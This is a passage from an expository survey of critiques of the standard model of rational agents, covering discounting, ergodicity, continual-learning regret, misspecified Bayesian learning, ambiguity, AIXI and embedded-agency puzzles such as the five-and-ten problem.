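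That condition is hard to meet for human death. The risk of dying rises with age after childhood, so surviving has to lower a person's estimate of their risk by more than ageing raises it. In Halevy's model with an exponential prior, this happens only if a person's initial expected risk exceeds the rate at which risk grows with age. In rich countries, a young adult's risk is roughly one in a thousand per year, while the growth rate is around 9% per year, so the condition fails by a wide margin. The argument works better for promises. Someone who doubts that a stranger will pay next week can reasonably think that a stranger who is still paying after a year will also pay a week later.

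Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model can't explain why people actually change their minds. For example, a person may prefer in February to do seven hours of tax work on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April, but put the work off when April comes. They argue that surviving should make the agent even more determined to keep to its plan. But in the exact calculation, the ratio between the two values stays the same, as it did for the 70 and the 80.

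Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation for preference reversals is that rewards may arrive early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are better but will probably ripen later. At first the bird prefers them, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass and they stay unripe, early ripening becomes less likely, and the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. The switch is a sound response to evidence, but an observer who sees only the switch might wrongly conclude that the bird's preferences are inconsistent.

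These results favour the standard model in one respect, because it can treat death as a state with no further reward and the rate of death as part of the hidden state. The ordinary filter then accounts for the risk of death in place of a discount. But the survival probability, 1/(1 + kt), has an infinite sum over all future steps, because the prior gives some weight to death rates arbitrarily close to zero. An agent that is certain to die eventually may therefore have an infinite expected lifetime, and it still can't rank plans by their undiscounted totals.

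### Discounts that change with the situation

Risk depends on where an agent is and what it does, so a discount that represents survival should depend on both. Pitis argues that rational preferences can require a varying discount even when survival is not at issue. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100.

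Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that switch paths, and the following numbers lead to the values he reports. Jumping from the middle path to the low one has a utility of 80 if done at once and 70 if done one step later. Going down from the high path as fast as possible has a utility of 70, and waiting one step first has a utility of 60.

With γ = 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Walking there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, when it should be 0. The reward for a step along the high path has to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and walking there forever is worth −30, when it should be 50. The model therefore ranks the two paths in the wrong order. Changing γ does not help, because with these numbers the middle path is always worth 10 more than the high path.

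A separate discount for each path fits every utility. The middle path has a reward of 0 per step and a discount of 0.875, and the high path has a reward of 25 per step and a discount of 0.5. Walking the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and leaving it after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four correspond to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The others require that actions the agent will never have occasion to take do not matter, that its plans for after an action agree with its preferences once it has acted, and that the distant future matters less and less. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

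U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, π)]

Here Γ(s, a) is the discount for that state and action, and E averages over the next state s′. Bowling and colleagues later reached a similar equation for histories, with discounts of at most 1. Pitis allows Γ to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled out discounts above 1 because utilities would grow without limit if the same transition repeated forever. Pitis replies that some transitions can't repeat, so a chess player, for example, needn't evaluate an endless series of the same pawn move.

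A defender of the standard model can often restore a constant γ by adding an imaginary chance of death. Giving the high path a survival probability of 0.5/0.9 per step, with zero utility after death, changes the agent's choices in the same way as lowering the path's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5. This keeps the model's mathematics but makes the table T partly fictional, since the path isn't dangerous. It doesn't work for a Γ above 1, because a survival probability can't exceed 1.

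Another defence of the standard model uses a theorem that Pitis himself proves. For any γ below 1, some reward function makes the truly optimal policy optimal in the standard model too, and gives it the correct utility. But the standard model may still misrank the other policies, as it misranked the middle and high paths. This would not matter to an agent that always found the optimum, but it can mislead one that must settle for a suboptimal policy, including any bounded-optimal agent.

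### One life or many

The standard model averages over the possible outcomes of a plan, but an agent lives through only one of them. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a repeated bet. Someone starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

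The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, while the median player has about 0.52. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very large fortunes account for most of the average.

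A process is *ergodic* if the average over many parallel runs at one time equals the average over time within a single run. The bet is not ergodic, and Baumann and colleagues argue that this makes its expected value a poor objective for an agent concerned with its own long-run performance. A standard learning algorithm, trained on a version of the bet in which it could choose how much to stake, also ended with less than it started with. Using average reward does not solve the problem, because policies are still compared by an expectation over runs.

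The classic reply is that the agent should value money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Staking everything changes log wealth by an expected ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053, so an agent that maximises expected log wealth refuses to do it. If the agent can choose its stake, it bets a quarter of its wealth each time. Its wealth then rises by 12.5% or falls by 10%, and typical growth is about 0.6% per round. The standard model can include this by making the reward for each round the change in log wealth. The rewards then add up to the total change, so maximising their expected sum also maximises typical growth.

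The two sides therefore agree about this bet but justify the logarithm differently. Ergodicity theorists derive it from the way wealth multiplies, so if each round instead added 50 or took away 40 regardless of wealth, they would have the agent maximise expected money. Expected-utility theorists take the logarithm to describe what the agent values, so they would keep it in both games.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that favouring long-run growth is itself a preference, which others need not share. An agent that values every unit of money equally has reason to stake everything for 100 rounds, despite the 86% chance of ending up behind. A large group that pooled its wealth after every round would also be right to do so, since each member's wealth would then grow by close to 5% per round. The bet therefore does not refute expected utility, but it does show that a designer who uses money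 or points directly as the reward may get an agent that almost always ends up ruined.

Existing theory can handle Baumann and colleagues' other main example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, and the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct will eventually be destroyed. If the model includes "destroyed" as a state, the safe route has the higher average reward, and a patient enough discounted agent also prefers it. The discounted agent's choice again depends on γ. If each trip's points are counted when the trip ends, the direct route is worth more at γ = 0.999 (about 4,440 against 3,960), and the safe route is worth more at γ = 0.9995 (about 7,960 against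 5,930).

### Learning without an end

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan criticise the assumption that learning is a search for a solution. A program can learn backgammon or Go by playing many games, then stop learning once it plays well. The mathematics makes this assumption seem natural, since every finite Markov decision problem with a visible state and a discounted reward has an optimal policy that the agent could find and keep. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan propose treating learning as *adaptation*, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach an optimum. They leave open how to measure its progress.

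A defender of the standard model can point out that its optimal policies already adapt. The tiger agent follows a fixed rule for responding to evidence, but its behaviour under that rule changes with every sound. An agent that filters over candidate tables keeps learning for as long as the evidence surprises it. The proposal therefore matters most when the agent can't represent a good enough rule, or when no candidate table fits a world much larger than the agent.

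Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure for agents without a final task. They argue that four common practices in reinforcement learning support one another: modelling the world as a Markov decision process, treating a finished policy as the goal, scoring it by expected total reward, and testing it in tasks that restart. Estimating an expected total requires many runs from similar starting points, but an agent in the real world can't return to an earlier state. Their measure evaluates the agent's behaviour in the situations the agent actually meets, and assumes only that the probabilities of the next observation depend on the history and the action.

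At each step, the agent's learning rule uses the history to select one of a limited set of simple policies, which choose actions from the agent's own summary of that history. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to these selections, such as "always use policy π instead". The regret for not having made this change, averaged over T steps, is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ [ G_φ(hₜ) − G(hₜ) ]

Here hₜ is the history at step t. G(hₜ) is the discounted reward the agent expects over the next H steps if it carries on as it is, and G_φ(hₜ) is what it would expect if it applied the deviation from then on. H is large enough that later rewards hardly count. An agent is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero as T grows, in any environment.

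How demanding regret is as a measure of success depends on which policies the comparison includes. Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day through corridor A or corridor B, and only the current day's delivery counts. A is clear for the first 100 days and blocked for the next 100, while B is the reverse. A robot that always takes A makes 100 deliveries. The policy "always take B" would also have made 100, so the robot's regret relative to that policy is zero. But a robot with a one-day memory could also follow the policy "switch corridors after a failure". Applied to the situations the robot actually met, that policy would have succeeded on 199 days, so the regret relative to it is about 0.5 deliveries per day.

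This measure still uses discounting, since Bowling and Elelimy keep the axioms that give rise to it, but the discounting restarts at every step and all steps have equal weight. If an agent settles on one policy in a well-behaved world, the long-run average of G(hₜ) is, by Naik and colleagues' identity, close to the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ. The deviation, however, is judged from the states the agent visited, not from those the deviation would have led to.

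One objection is that nobody can know how much reward an agent would have received by acting differently. Bowling and Elelimy answer that the agent can estimate this if it randomises its actions enough. For instance, if it takes corridor B on a tenth of its trips, it can count each reward from those trips ten times to estimate what always taking B would yield. This evidence may be hard for a robot to gather, since some actions are too dangerous to try even occasionally.

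A deviation would also have led the agent into different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept this but argue that the measure still has a clear meaning, which is how much the agent would prefer to have applied the change in the situations it actually faced. This avoids guessing at an entire alternative life, but it also means that an early disaster can vanish from the score. If a robot drives into a stairwell on its first day and can't get out, no policy would earn anything afterwards, so every later comparison is zero, and the regret for the first day shrinks towards zero as T grows. The regret of a robot that delivers parcels successfully for years may also tend to zero.

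Bowling and Elelimy concede that agents cannot be ranked by regret, because two agents may meet different situations, and the one with less regret may only have had fewer good options to miss. Bowling and Elelimy think an intuitive partial ranking may be possible, but benchmarks may still have to compare agents by expected discounted reward.

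## The view that real agents cannot list every possibility in advance

Changing the measure of success doesn't change the belief part of the standard model. A Bayesian filter can move probability between states on its list, such as from the fourth floor to the seventh, but it can't add a state that the list left out, such as a basement. Critics argue that real agents never have a complete list, and that an agent may be rational without acting as if it had one.

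### Small worlds

Savage stated this limit in the book that contains his theorem. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent that takes the first proverb literally chooses a single policy for its whole life, covering everything it might observe. Savage's theory describes this kind of choice, but he thought using the theory everywhere would be "utterly ridiculous". *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay by Savage's son (2020), quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way. Savage restricted the theory to *small worlds*, in which the agent can consider every possibility before choosing a policy.

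Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why the restriction matters. Savage thought that people have to work to make their probabilities consistent. They start with snap judgments, work out what they would believe after each possible piece of evidence, and revise the judgments until everything fits. Savage did this himself when someone pointed out that his answers to Allais's choices violated his own axioms. Once an agent has finished this work, updating by Bayes' rule only applies conclusions it has already reached. But if an event occurs whose implications the agent never examined, it has good reason to rethink its judgments, and the new ones may differ from the old in any way.

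The list of possibilities grows very quickly as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 states. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, and with only two outcomes, the number of these functions has 315,653 digits.

Most functions from states to outcomes are options that nobody could have. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) discusses a woman who leaves one job for another. Suppose she has three jobs to choose from and each could turn out in four ways. A state must specify how each job would turn out, so there are 4³ = 64 states. That gives 4⁶⁴ functions from states to outcomes, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and only three of them are real jobs. One of the others is an imaginary job that goes well exactly when all three real jobs would have gone badly. It is hard to see why having no opinion about it would make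 her irrational.

The model can still apply when the number of possibilities is large. If the twenty features are independent, a program can store their probabilities as twenty numbers. A defender of the model can treat any remaining difficulty as a limit on computation, which bounded optimality already covers.

An agent can also shorten the list by grouping states together, but the right grouping may change with its body. *Epistemic Memory* (Ho, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tells objects apart by colour in good light and only by shape or heat in the dark. The paper proves that if two sensing conditions call for different groupings, any fixed grouping must make errors in at least one of them. A robot could avoid the problem by keeping a probability for every ungrouped state, with the lighting as part of the state, so the result counts against fixed groupings more than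 against the filter. For this reason, the paper's remedy keeps probabilities within each group.

### When the truth is not on the list

A more serious problem arises when the true world is missing from the list. Learning is reliable under *realizability*, the assumption that the agent gives the true world a positive probability at the start. For example, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that if the true theory is on a countable list and has a positive starting probability, then under standard conditions its probability almost surely tends to 1.

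Without realizability, this can fail even for a coin. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent allows only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The agent starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore 1.5 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. When heads lead by 12, the agent is more than 99% sure that the probability of heads is 0.6, and when tails lead by 12, it is equally sure that the probability is 0.4.

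The typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses, but the lead also keeps returning to zero. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of its two hypotheses, and eventually it will be just as sure of the other. Before the first toss, the agent correctly gave heads a probability of 0.5. Updating on the evidence then moved it away from that prediction, even though it followed Bayes' rule at every step.

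*Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) presents a similar example under the name "Berk's paradox". *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that an agent with a wrong list ends up considering only the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its belief need not converge if several are equally close. When one hypothesis is closest, the agent becomes certain of it, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. If the coin's true bias were 0.55, the agent would become certain that it was 0.6.

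The coin agent is immune to Dutch books, but whenever it is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, it will pay almost 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth 50 cents on average.

An agent's own actions can also keep it confused. Suppose the delivery robot is sure that exactly one of two corridors is crowded, when both are. Whenever it meets a crowd in corridor A, it becomes more confident that B is clear and switches to B, where it meets another crowd and switches back. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes the stable outcomes that such agents can reach, in which the agent's belief is the best available fit to the data its own actions produce. The robot never reaches such an outcome by staying in one corridor, and instead divides its time about equally between the two. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified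 Models* (2019) reports the same pattern in some earlier economic examples, where the agent keeps changing its action but the frequency of each action settles.

### Learning more cautiously

One remedy is to react less to evidence. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × Bayesian update

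The weight w shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance to 1/n after n observations. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to the mixture of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth. In the coin example, an equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts heads with probability 0.5, so the cautious agent learns to predict the fair coin correctly.

Some forms of caution would not help here, including the exponent that Papamarkou and colleagues used to discount repeated reports. With an exponent of 0.5, each head multiplies the odds by about 1.22 instead of 1.5, so the odds swing more slowly but never stop swinging.

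Huggins and Miller (2020) propose another method in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. The agent draws many new data sets at random from its record, with repetition allowed, applies Bayes' rule to each and averages the resulting probabilities. After 10,000 tosses with 100 more heads than tails, the ordinary odds in favour of a 0.6 chance of heads are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The averaged probability is only about 0.84, because roughly 16% of the redrawn sets have more tails than heads.

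Caution is a disadvantage when the agent needs to know which hypothesis is true, and not just what to predict. In one of Bervoets and colleagues' examples, a signal points to the true state two thirds of the time, but the agent thinks it does so 90% of the time. A Bayesian agent becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious agent's probability for it stops at 17/24, or about 0.71.

The agent also can't justify its caution from its own beliefs. If it is certain that the bias is 0.4 or 0.6, then by Greaves and Wallace's theorem it expects Bayes' rule to give the most accurate results. To prefer the cautious rule, it must suspect that its list is wrong, but it can't express that suspicion in its probabilities because it assigns zero to everything outside the list.

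### Evidence and consistency

Gilboa and colleagues argue that Bayesian belief is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. To show that it is not sufficient, they imagine a graduate student who is deluded even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. He is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him.

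Their argument that it is not necessary uses two coins. You have tossed the first 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and you know nothing about the second. The Bayesian approach requires a probability of heads for each coin. Symmetry suggests 0.5 for both, but only the first coin's probability rests on evidence.

A Bayesian can answer that the two beliefs respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the agent initially considered every bias equally likely for each coin. If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of another head rises to 0.505 for the first and 0.917 for the second. This answers the complaint that the model can't represent how much evidence the agent has. But before those ten tosses, the agent still values a single bet on either coin equally, and Gilboa and colleagues reply that the agent now needs a reason for its starting probabilities over biases.

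Most real questions lack the symmetry that justifies giving both sides of a coin equal probability. We can't estimate the probability of a coming war from the frequency of past wars, because circumstances differ too much, and nobody who knows about war would treat war and peace as equally likely by default. Gilboa and colleagues think it can be more rational in such cases to admit to having no probability than to make one up.

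Gilboa and colleagues argue against combining two demands, that the list of states cover everything and that the agent have a single probability distribution over it. Any evidence that could guide the choice of distribution must itself be part of a state, so the agent needs probabilities from before it had that evidence. They accept Bayesian methods on a limited list of states, especially a list that has worked in similar problems.

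In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) proposes a different test, under which a choice is irrational for a person if they would be embarrassed by an analysis they could have carried out at the time. Failing to play chess perfectly is therefore not irrational. But Gilboa admits that someone too dull to follow the analysis will pass more easily than someone who understands it.

### Sets of probabilities

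Gilboa and Schmeidler's best-known alternative, from 1989, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest, as the agent at the three-coloured urn does.

They designed the rule for agents with too little information, but it also explains the result of an experiment of Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct guess about a ball's colour wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because both red and black would have to be more likely in the first urn than in the second. If an agent considers any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 possible for the second urn, the worst-case expected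 value of a bet on either colour is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

The rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss, besides making an agent abandon its plans. Suppose the agent pays $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The agent also knows nothing about some obscure claim, so its probabilities for the claim run from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both answers tells the agent whether "the coin landed heads" and "the claim is true" have the same truth value.

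If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the claim is true. If they don't match, it landed heads exactly when the claim is false. Either way, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to zero and the agent will sell it for $1, losing $49. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman named this widening of the probability range *dilation* in 1993.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to restore consistency by requiring the initial set to contain every combination of the beliefs the agent may hold later. In this example, the enlarged set gives heads any probability from 0 to 1 before the friend speaks. The agent then keeps to its plans, but it won't pay even $1 for the ticket on a fair coin. The agent could instead refuse to listen to the friend, but that means turning down free information.

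Sets of probabilities also leave the list of states unchanged. If the coin agent used many different starting odds for 0.6 against 0.4, each head would multiply them all by 1.5, so the odds would rise and fall together. Using a set helps an agent that can list the possibilities but doesn't know how likely each one is, while an agent whose list is incomplete needs a way to extend it.

### Adding a possibility

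The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called *reverse Bayesianism*, which says that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose the office robot gives probability 0.6 to the fourth floor and 0.4 to the seventh, and then discovers that the building has a basement. If it gives the basement 0.1, the other two become 0.54 and 0.36. Conditional on the basement being ruled out, they are still 0.6 and 0.4.

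The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can rightly change the old ratios. Suppose a detective thinks the cook and the gardener equally likely to be guilty, and then realises that a secret passage might lead from the kitchen to the scene. The cook should now be the likelier suspect. A defender of the rule can reply that the ratio still holds on the assumption that nobody used a passage, and that the detective's old hypotheses tacitly included that assumption. This reply saves the rule here, but the agent must then work out what its old hypotheses tacitly included before it can apply the rule.

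The rule also does not determine how much probability the basement should get. The standard arguments for Bayes' rule do not help either, because they assume that the agent could list in advance everything it might learn.

### Odysseus and the growing tree

Karni and Vierø's models still contain a larger space of conceivable states, which the theorist can describe even if the agent can't. Hammond (2026) tries to do without such a space in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. A decision tree is a diagram whose branches represent the agent's choices and the events that may follow. Hammond "enlivens" a tree by adding branches that the agent had not modelled.

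His main example comes from Homer. Sailors who know nothing of the Sirens see two options, a direct route past an island that gets them home early and a detour that gets them home late. They take the direct route, hear the Sirens and die. The sorceress Kirke (Circe) gives Odysseus a series of larger decision trees. The first adds the danger that sailors who hear the song will stay and die. The next adds the option of blocking the crew's ears with wax. The last adds the option of tying Odysseus to the mast with his ears open, so that he can hear the song and survive. At each stage, Odysseus learns of options and outcomes missing from the previous tree, rather than learning which branch of a fixed tree he is on.

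No agent can follow every branch to its end, so Hammond also lets the agent cut branches off. At each cut, the agent estimates the expected utility that a full analysis of the missing part would have found. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching and estimate the value of a position. The agent then chooses the branch with the highest expected value, acts, revises the tree and repeats.

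Suppose that arriving early by the direct route is worth 10 and arriving late by the detour is worth 8. A cautious sailor who has never heard of Sirens adds a branch to the direct route for "something I haven't thought of" and values it at −50. If this branch has probability p, the direct route is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. The detour is better whenever p exceeds 1/30, so the sailor can act sensibly without knowing what the danger is.

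Hammond's result is narrower than the story may suggest. His earlier theorems showed that in a fixed finite tree, an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences are continuous and its behaviour depends, roughly, only on the consequences it can still reach. The new paper extends these results to trees with cuts and additions. The agent can measure the utility of a new outcome against two old ones, so its old utilities need not change. Its old probabilities also stay the same, conditional on nothing new happening, as in reverse Bayesianism.

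The results assume that every probability in the tree is positive and that the tree stops growing after finitely many additions. They don't determine the −50 or the p, and Hammond accepts that a fuller theory of rationality would require the agent to justify such numbers. A chess program knows the rules, so it can estimate a position by playing out many random games from it, but the sailor can't simulate unknown dangers. Hammond also grants that nothing can be said about additions that the agent doesn't model at all. His theory therefore doesn't help the first sailors, who never suspected that their tree was incomplete. It shows that an agent can keep using expected utility while its list grows, if it expects surprises and can put a value on them.

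### "Something else" and every program

Defenders of a fixed list can similarly allow for surprises by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". To update it, the agent must know how likely each observation would be if something else were true. Suppose the coin agent gives 1% to a catch-all that predicts heads with probability 0.5. After about 225 tosses, evenly split between heads and tails, the catch-all overtakes the other two hypotheses combined. But this works only because the catch-all happens to predict correctly. If a machine strictly alternated heads and tails, the agent would settle on the catch-all and keep treating each toss as unpredictable.

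A catch-all hypothesis is still useful as a warning. When its probability rises, the agent knows that its other hypotheses are predicting badly and can look for new ones or call for help. To plan, however, the agent also needs to know what its actions would lead to if none of those other hypotheses were true, and it has to make up those values, as Hammond's sailor does.

A more ambitious reply is to put every computable hypothesis on the list. The *Solomonoff prior* does this by running random bits as a program on a universal computer, which gives each program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The fair coin and the alternating machine both have short programs, so an agent with this prior would learn either one quickly.

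*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a guarantee that holds even if the world is not computable. Let π(h) be the agent's prior probability for hypothesis h. The agent's probability for any series of observations is at least π(h) times the probability that h gives it. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score can never fall more than log 1/π(h) below that of h. If h is a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs.

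The guarantee compares the agent only with the hypotheses on its list. The original coin agent has such a guarantee too, since it never falls more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses, even as its belief swings between them. The Solomonoff prior has a far better list, but a bound of 1,000 bits still allows the agent to be completely unsure about 1,000 yes-or-no questions that the right program would have answered with certainty. A robot near a stairwell may fall and be destroyed before it has faced that many.

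Good predictions also don't ensure good actions. *Embedded Agency* notes that the known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with this prior, all assume realizability. No program can compute the prior exactly, so any agent anyone could build must leave out some of the hypotheses. AIXI is not computable either, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to close this gap with a prior over universes that include the agent.

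## The view that the agent is part of the world it reasons about

None of AIXI's hypotheses about the world includes AIXI itself. Critics attribute this omission to the fixed boundary between agent and environment, which they think no physical agent has. They want a theory of rational action for agents that run on the same processes as everything else in the world.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

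Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are programs q that take in the agent's actions and put out observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program that doesn't reproduce its history, and follows the policy π that maximises

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) G(π, q)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, which sets its weight as in the Solomonoff prior. G(π, q) is the total reward that π would go on to collect if q were the world. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to think about their own brain.

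AIXI gives weight only to computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI has a weight of zero. Limiting the agent's computation does not solve the problem. An agent that simulates every world a computer can run in a million operations needs far more than a million operations itself, so none of those worlds can contain it.

Simply adding the missing agent does not solve the problem either. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other may be following, and the first agent's best policy is not on the second's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change its best policy to one missing from the first agent's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that the lists must already be rich enough to contain the agents that use them.

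Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such lists in 2015. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and their *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. This makes the machine's probability of printing 1 exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle's definition permits a random answer.

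Agents with access to such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider this version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. But this version still assumes unlimited computing power.

### What the boundary hides

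*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. First, the agent shares its storage with the environment. Then the environment also performs all of the agent's computations, so the agent is a block of memory that the world's ordinary processes read and change. The paper's measure of intelligence combines bounded optimality with an earlier measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments.

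Wyeth and Hutter think this framework captures every problem of embedding, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. *Embedded Agency* objects that the framework relies on a designer outside the universe who selects an agent to put into it.

A POMDP can include a state in which the robot no longer works, but because it separates the agent from the environment, it cannot include a fault that leaves the robot working with a corrupted belief. If a fault changes a stored probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the filter treats 0.9 as the correct summary of the history and updates from it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory issues of intelligent agents*, point out that models such as AIXI assume a perfect memory of the whole history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of an environment that can alter it.

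The boundary between agent and environment also leaves out the time that thinking takes. In a POMDP, the environment changes only when the agent acts, but a real tiger may move while the agent is still computing.

Copies of the agent cause a different problem. Suppose two delivery robots with the same program and identical histories meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each can go ahead or pull into a doorway. If the program is deterministic, both always do the same thing, so they never pass. If each robot tosses its own coin, there is a one-half probability in each round that exactly one goes ahead. Randomising therefore beats every deterministic program, which can't happen in an ordinary POMDP. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports Orseau and Ring's related result that unpredictable agents can do better than deterministic ones.

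### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The table T in a POMDP gives the consequences of every action, including those the agent never takes. An agent can go wrong when it must instead work out these consequences from a description of a world that contains its own program. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

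The agent knows its own source code and the world's. The world's code pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent's code searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

The search may unexpectedly succeed, because in formal logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

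1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it, and takes the $5 because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only the two pieces of code, so the agent's logic can reproduce it.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a logical system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof.
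5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is using a logical conditional to judge an action it doesn't take, and a longer search only makes it more certain to find the proof.

Changing the agent's code helps only in easy cases. If the agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, starting with the shortest, it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But when the world's code is harder to follow, that proof gets longer while the misleading ones barely do, so the agent may find a misleading one first.

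The difficulty also remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. An agent certain that it will take the $5 has to divide zero by zero to find the expected utility of taking the $10. If it is somewhat uncertain about its own action, it can calculate that expected utility, but the result may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to turn out badly because it imagines itself malfunctioning there, so it keeps going left.

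A more promising remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns from experience that the $10 is worth more. But these trials show only what happens when the agent departs from its normal policy. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent whose normal policy is to steal. Random trials would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

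A defender of the standard model can say that the office robot doesn't have this problem, because it has a table of consequences and never reads its own code. *Embedded Agency* agrees that the effect of a different action is easy to see from outside, where one can put a different agent into the problem and compare the results. It also doesn't predict that intelligent machines will get stuck this way. The example shows that the standard model takes as given what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and nobody has a general account of how an agent inside the world should work that out.

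### Agents that can change themselves

An agent made of ordinary parts may be able to alter its own program. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges possible futures by its present utility function. Such an agent sees that changing its goals would make it serve its present ones less well.

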